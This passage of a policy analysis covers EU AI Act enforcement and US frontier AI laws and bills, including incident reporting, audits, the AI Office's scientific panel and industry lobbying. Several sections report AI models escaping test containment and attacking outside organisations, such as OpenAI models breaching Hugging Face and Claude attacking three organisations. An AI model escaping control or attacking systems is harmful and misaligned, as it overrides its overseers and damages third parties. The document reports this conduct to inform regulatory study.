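The two-week limit comes from the rules governing the panel, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It is the closest thing in the system to a duty to respond, but the AI Office can ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it. The office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but not when it closes an alert, and nobody has to tell the public that an alert existed. British ministers, by contrast,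 must publish their reasons if they set a different number from the one the Climate Change Committee recommends.

A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Someone who thought the Commission had wrongly closed an alert would have a much weaker case, because the Act leaves that decision to the Commission.

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission invited applications between June and September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It appointed 60 experts, the maximum, on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any of these countries. Members serve renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the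 panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, is also a member.

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interests, their own or a close relative's, that others might reasonably see as compromising, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

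The ban does not cover past jobs, such as Miles Brundage's former role leading policy research at OpenAI. It also does not mention contracts held by a member's employer, such as Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn co-founded and which has tested models for several developers. Both members' declarations are public, and there is no sign that either has acted improperly. People who understand the most advanced models have often worked with the few companies that make them, so a stricter rule would have deprived the panel of much of its expertise.

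The panel's dependence on the AI Office is a larger weakness. The office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rules provide pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

Evidence is also hard to share. A member leading a task can ask the office to obtain a company's documents if a third of the panel (20 people) agrees. If the office consents, only that member and two colleagues may see the documents. An alert needs the votes of at least 31 members, so most of those voting would have to rely on the judgement of these three people.

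### The first enforcement cases

No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November without mentioning one. The panel could still have issued one, since the rules allow its advice to stay unpublished to protect trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests.

The panel has affected enforcement informally. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. After a special meeting on 9 October, panel members contributed to the AI Office's questions for both companies. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as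 a result.

An alert would have added little here, because the companies had already disclosed the incidents and the Commission can use its powers without one. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had sent its first formal information requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Alerts would matter more for a danger that the Commission had missed or preferred not to address.

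As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research activities and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the panel, which would have less information if companies could lawfully withhold such incidents.

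Three campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the rules fully. They said the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute.

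The grounds for an alert also limit how much long-range analysis the panel can put into this process. A "concrete identifiable risk" is a danger that someone can already point to in an existing model. At the October meeting, members also discussed whether models are becoming harder to monitor and whether AI systems might soon improve themselves. A warning about an industry-wide trend would fit poorly into an alert about one model. The panel can hold public hearings on such subjects and publish the conclusions, but the AI Office does not have to answer them within two weeks.

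### Companies and the code of practice

The Act states the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models broadly, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and companies that don't must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

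Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against business lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had received privileged access. The big companies had attended special workshops with the code's chairs, while civil society groups mostly took part in much larger meetings. A March draft had listed some risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. The final text names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers decide whether their models pose other systemic risks.

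This is moderate evidence of influence. The drafters had good reason to consult the companies that would have to follow the code, and a change between drafts does not show who caused it. Meta's refusal suggests the industry did not get everything it wanted.

The code still leaves much to interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published a study of just one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work, and it offers a checklist for dividing these jobs.

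### Reviews on a calendar

Article 112 requires the Commission to check once a year whether to change the list of high-risk uses of AI and the list of banned practices, and to send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required two reports every four years. One, first due by 2 August 2028, covers whether to add new areas to the high-risk list and whether supervision works. The other, first due by 2 August 2029, covers the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency. The Commission must propose amendments only "if necessary", so a review can end with no change.

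The Commission can make some changes itself through delegated acts, which are rules that a law authorises it to write. It must use them to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations when needed to reflect the state of the art, for example because developers need less computing power for the same result. It can therefore lower the threshold as well as raise it, unlike the official in the July text of the American FRONTIER Act. It may also add high-risk uses within the areas already listed. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time, and can revoke the power. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

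This arrangement suits a fast-moving technology better than New Zealand's three-year briefings or the American ten-year report. The Commission does not have to wait for a new law, and elected bodies keep a veto. But a change happens only if the Commission decides it is necessary, and no stated finding forces that decision. The Commission could fail to act on research showing that dangerous models fall below the threshold, although the panel could respond with an alert asking it to classify a particular model as a systemic risk.

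Delegated acts cannot add to the list of banned practices. In 2026 the EU added two bans, one on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent and one on tools that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original bill contained neither, but Parliament and the Council added them after a scandal over sexualised images of real people generated by the chatbot Grok. In this case, public outcry and a bill already under way changed the law faster than a scheduled review.

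### Assessing effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system may affect people's rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These organisations must describe how and for how long they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could cause, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. They must keep the assessment up to date and send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

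The AI Office has drafted a template that organisations must use once it is final. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk's newsletter, and plans to turn the template into an automated online tool. This could make assessments easier to compare, but it may also encourage people to fill in a form without much thought.

Article 27 imposes a procedural duty, so an organisation may go ahead after finding a serious risk, and the authority does not have to approve the system. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the Act sets no score that leads to stricter safeguards. The duty does not cover most private employers, even though the Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk. Public authorities must enter a summary of their assessment in an EU database, but entries on policing and migration go into a non-public section.

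The assessment also covers only one organisation's use of one system, so it misses dangers in the underlying model, which the duties on general-purpose models are supposed to cover. No organisation has yet had to complete an assessment, because the EU postponed the duty until 2 December 2027.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, postponed the high-risk rules. Under the Commission's version, the rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, or on fixed final dates if it never did. Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates. That was an improvement, because the start no longer depends on the Commission's judgement, and delaying it again would take another law.

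| Obligation | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

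The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law took effect on 27 July, shortly before the deadline it postponed. The law also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The part of the Act most relevant to catastrophic risk therefore stayed in place, while the protections for job applicants, borrowers and suspects were delayed.

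The delay also weakens the scheduled reviews. Under the review timetable set in 2024, the Commission's first report on the high-risk areas would be due only eight months after the rules for most of them begin, and on the same day that the rules for products begin. The Commission would have very little experience to evaluate.

### Were the standards really late?

Harmonised standards are technical specifications from Europe's standards bodies, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The Commission had wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the work slipped into 2026. Without them, each company would have had to interpret broad requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, and pay for tests that it might later need to repeat. Some governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission and companies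 argued that starting on time would have raised costs and caused confusion without adding much safety.

The standards were late, but the EU had an alternative to delaying the rules. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies miss a deadline. This would have been hard to do quickly, and the Commission had missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the main standards committee came from companies or consultancies. There is no evidence that they slowed the work deliberately, but industry wanted the delay, and the late standards were the justification for it.

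In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, openly called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed the delay. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also called for a pause on the high-risk rules, so support was not limited to firms that stood to gain. The sequence suggests that lobbying mattered, but the change is hard to call regulatory capture because elected legislators approved it in public. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, advised against slowing the rules down, particularly for high-risk systems.

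### A shortcut around impact assessment

The Commission published a full impact assessment before proposing the AI Act in 2021, but relied on a shorter staff document for the Omnibus. It estimated that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Italian think tank I-Com (2026) argued in a background paper that the package needed a full assessment to quantify the trade-off between social effects and efficiency. Such an assessment would have required the Commission to estimate what people might lose while the high-risk rules were on hold, as well as what companies would save.

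The EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has criticised the same habit after investigating three other sets of proposals that the Commission had rushed through as urgent. They covered companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), dated 23 June, confirmed that the procedural failings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations without defining urgency or properly recording its reasons. In the sustainability case, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The inquiry did not cover the Digital Omnibus.

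The Commission promised to record and publish its reasons for future exemptions, and to publish the supporting evidence within three months of a proposal. But its list of factors that can make a proposal urgent includes a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could apply to almost anything a government wants to do quickly. Complainants also pointed out that the commissioner responsible for simplifying EU law decides on exemptions, even for their own proposals. The Ombudsman cannot overturn a law or force the Commission to comply. She closed the cases and said she would monitor the matter through future complaints and the Commission's revision of its rules.

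According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Commission plans a wider "digital fitness check" for the first quarter of 2027 to assess the combined effect of EU digital laws. The check could lead to further amendments before the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply.

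## Frontier AI reporting laws and bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law like the EU's, so states were the first in the country to impose duties on developers of the most capable models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will follow in January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they require much less of the officials and legislators who receive the reports.

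### What California collects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

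Companies must also report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

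The internal-use summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to long-range risk analysis, since they deal with harm that has not happened yet. But Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and nothing requires it to tell legislators what the summaries contain. From 1 January 2027 it must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report, but only on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and combined form. The report must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Only a handful of companies are large enough to have to report to Cal OES, so the yearly report may contain little once officials have removed details that would identify them.

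The statute says only that officials "may" pass individual incident reports to legislators. CalMatters (2025), a California news site, wrote more definitely that the reports would go to the Legislature and the governor, possibly with redactions, and would stay closed to the public.

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but nobody has to act on them. The Legislature does not have to hold a hearing, and the governor does not have to reply. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks the law. Cal OES had no summary due before 2027, and none was public by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how legislators use the summaries.

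### The incidents that fell outside the law

SB 53 had its first real test in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model that escapes from a test and attacks another company usually injures nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

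The July 2026 text of the federal FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives bill, dropped the condition. It lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident in itself, along with any theft of the model's numerical parameters. That wording would produce more reports, some of them trivial, but they would include the near misses that give a government time to prepare.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, treats the law as a way of generating evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. The guide recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it strengthen the organisations that do the checking. In August 2026, Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California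 to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company had also called for amendments "to expand safeguards".

### Expert advice that became law

Of all the AI laws, SB 53 has the clearest link to commissioned analysis. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025. According to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around their recommendations the next month. Newsom signed it in September. The timing and Wiener's account make the link about as well documented as the one between the British climate committee's advice and the net zero target.

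But no law required Newsom to ask for the advice or the Legislature to follow it. The report succeeded because a senator already had a bill under way and the governor would have found it awkward to veto his own experts' ideas. A governor less interested in the subject could have shelved the report, as the Reagan administration did with Global 2000.

Newsom again sought expert advice in 2026. After AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies, he ordered state agencies in September to draft new rules and convened four experts. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's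 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the recommendations depend on his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has pledged to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

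### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. The office must publish an annual report, which legislators could use to question officials, but neither the Legislature nor the governor has to respond to it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

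The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than California's law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, tying the release decision directly to a safety finding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

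Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Until then, Illinois will depend on the companies' own accounts, as the other two states do.

An audit improves the first step from analysis to decision because someone other than the developer examines the evidence. It does little for the later steps unless an official must respond to a bad result. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, describes their common subject as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three lets officials stop a model's release because an assessment found it dangerous.

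### Four federal bills

The federal bills go further, because they would give the government a say in whether some models reach the public. Most are very new. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, which would expire after seven years, dates from September 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan and others in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, noted that the act went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

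*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three newer proposals. The table follows that comparison and adds details of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the July text of FRONTIER.

| Bill | Who assesses | Who receives the findings | What duty follows | Who can block a model | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department testing programme | The department, which sends Congress a plan for permanent rules | Developers must take part; Congress need not act on the plan | Nobody because of a test result, but a developer that refuses to take part may not release its model | Federal budget |
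| FRONTIER | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Developers must publish and follow their own safety plans; no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Developers may pay their auditors (July text) |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator must approve a model before its release | The regulator, by withholding approval | Unclear |
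| SAFE AI (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Department | Models must meet standards set by the government | Commerce secretary | Federal budget |

MONITOR is the only one of the four in which official inaction keeps a model off the market. Under SAFE AI and FRONTIER, officials could block a model but would not have to, just as the European Commission does not have to act on an alert from its scientific panel. Licensing gives developers waiting for approval a strong reason to supply evidence quickly. It also gives them a reason to lobby the regulator, and an understaffed regulator could hold up harmless models.

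Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company would face daily fines for staying out of the programme, but one that took part could still release its model after alarming test results. The results would inform Congress but would not require anyone to act.

FRONTIER's weak point is its standard for safeguards. Under the July text, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing both by size and probability. Nobody can yet estimate either reliably, and developers have the strongest incentive to produce large estimates of the benefits. The bill's rules for verifiers are better. An organisation would have to show that it was independent of the industry to get a licence. It would also have a reason not to be lenient, because it would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had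 reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

An under secretary of commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license them. A president who disliked the programme could weaken it through an ordinary personnel decision, much as President Obama left Medicare's payment board empty.

Of the three newer proposals, only the SAFE AI draft deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, or the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it would also include civil penalties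 and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

Most of these measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the emergency power would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, evaluators would arrive around the end of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem, although building an agency takes time.

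None of the four measures would require Congress itself to respond to a finding. Neither Transformer's comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of SAFE AI describes protected funding, so the evaluators would probably depend on yearly appropriations. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withholding its appropriation.

Bills that the current Congress has not passed will expire when it ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of these proposals will have to reintroduce them. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Prospects are better under the incoming Democratic majorities, although President Trump could veto anything they pass.

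### Whether federal law should replace state law

Until recently, the main dispute was over whether federal law should override state laws. The Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which FRONTIER grew, included a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged that the override made it harmful on balance. Supporters of an override say that one national rule would spare companies from complying with differing state rules.

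The three newer proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. This preserves stricter requirements and means California and New York would still receive reports if a federal agency stopped testing or lost its funding. SB 53 has one possible gap, because Cal OES may let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead, even if California receives no reports under that rule.

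### Acting by executive order

President Trump's administration has relied mostly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in New Vision. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is part of this approach. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Transformer, 2026). By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and Irwin also write that MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases.

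The White House can move much faster than Congress. It demanded auditors within weeks, while Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028 and SAFE AI's evaluators would take 18 months. But an executive order directs federal agencies, and it can penalise a private company only under a power Congress has already granted. Companies may cooperate because they sell to the government or fear harsher measures, and they can stop when those reasons weaken.

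An executive order on AI, like President Carter's order on environmental reviews, lasts only until a president revokes it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies, to require developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025, before the department had finished writing the permanent reporting rule.

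In December 2025, Trump also issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may make other states hesitate to pass one.

### What experts expected to work

The laws are too new to evaluate, so the best available evidence on their likely effects is a forecast by experts. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND report, describes an online Delphi study in which 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were. Participants gave their judgements separately, saw how the group had answered, and then answered again, over three rounds in January and February 2025.

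| Ranking | Categories |
|---|---|
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards |
| Least promising | Mandatory audits; government restrictions on who may act; mandatory safety standards |

The experts doubted most of the categories, and their doubts about feasibility grew between the first and last rounds. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures, helped by well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

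The ranking gives SB 53 some support because the law protects employees who report dangers and makes some risks public. It counts against the federal bills and Illinois's audits. But a policy's desirability and feasibility are different from its effect, so an expert may rate mandatory standards poorly because Congress would never pass them, or because industry would write them, and still think good ones would reduce risk.

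The experts in the study answered before any of the three state laws existed and before AI models had broken into outside companies during tests. Illinois adopted mandatory audits 17 months after the study's last round. A new panel might rank the same categories differently now, and a group of 24 cannot represent a whole field.

### Industry influence on the rules

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulation for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the influence of company money on academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none, or rules that favoured some goals over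 others. The study collected opinions about where influence occurs and did not measure it. Those opinions fit what has happened since, particularly on information, because companies still hold most of the evidence about their own models.

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act became weaker as they neared a governor's desk. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the final law did not. As with the EU's postponement, this sequence makes industry influence likely in both states but doesn't prove capture, and legislators had their own reasons to weaken the bills, such as avoiding another veto.

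People also move between the companies and the groups that advise on regulating them. Since contributing to Carnegie's guide, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third Cal OES. The guide lists these moves, but an adviser who hopes for a company job may still go easier on the industry, and outsiders could not tell.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would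 have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises these terms. The draft would also override some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. A weak federal law could also exhaust Congress's interest in the subject and prevent a stronger one. The month before, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others (ARI, 2026) had written to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

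Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies the company had advocated openly since June, including mandatory testing, public findings, independent evaluation and strong security. It conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and said it would rewrite that wording.

Some of the criticised features also appeared in the July version of FRONTIER, which used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion and let developers pay their auditors. The important differences were that Anthropic's proposal would not have required evaluators to hold a government licence, and that officials would have had to prove an imminent danger in court before they could act. When a risk is hard to measure, that burden of proof would almost always favour the developer.

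Companies often draft bills for legislators. This one had no sponsor and changed no law, but it shows what one company wanted. A newspaper published it, which allowed critics to object.

### Election money and the charge against Amodei

Companies and their leaders also spent heavily on both sides of the debate in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supported a single, light national framework instead of separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

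The AI industry's campaign spending does not seem to have achieved much. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, though AI decided few races. Spending can still influence politicians who win if it leads them to avoid a subject. Hashim and colleagues cite reporting that AI money in the 2028 election will far exceed spending in the midterms.

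In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge reflects an old worry in economics that established firms welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

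Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer for small companies, but a less convincing one for a rival just above the threshold, which would pay the same fixed costs as Anthropic out of smaller revenue.

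Hashim thought Anthropic's draft bill required too little of developers, while Sacks thought Amodei's plan required too much. Both could be right, since the two proposals differ, but Amodei's plan would also restrain Anthropic's own strongest models. Sacks needed an ethics waiver in 2025 to work on AI policy while he still had financial ties to the industry, though he denies any conflict. Whether Amodei's plan would protect the leading companies depends largely on its waiting period. A wait that applied only to the developer with the strongest model would give competitors a chance to catch up, but one that applied to everyone could preserve the leader's advantage.
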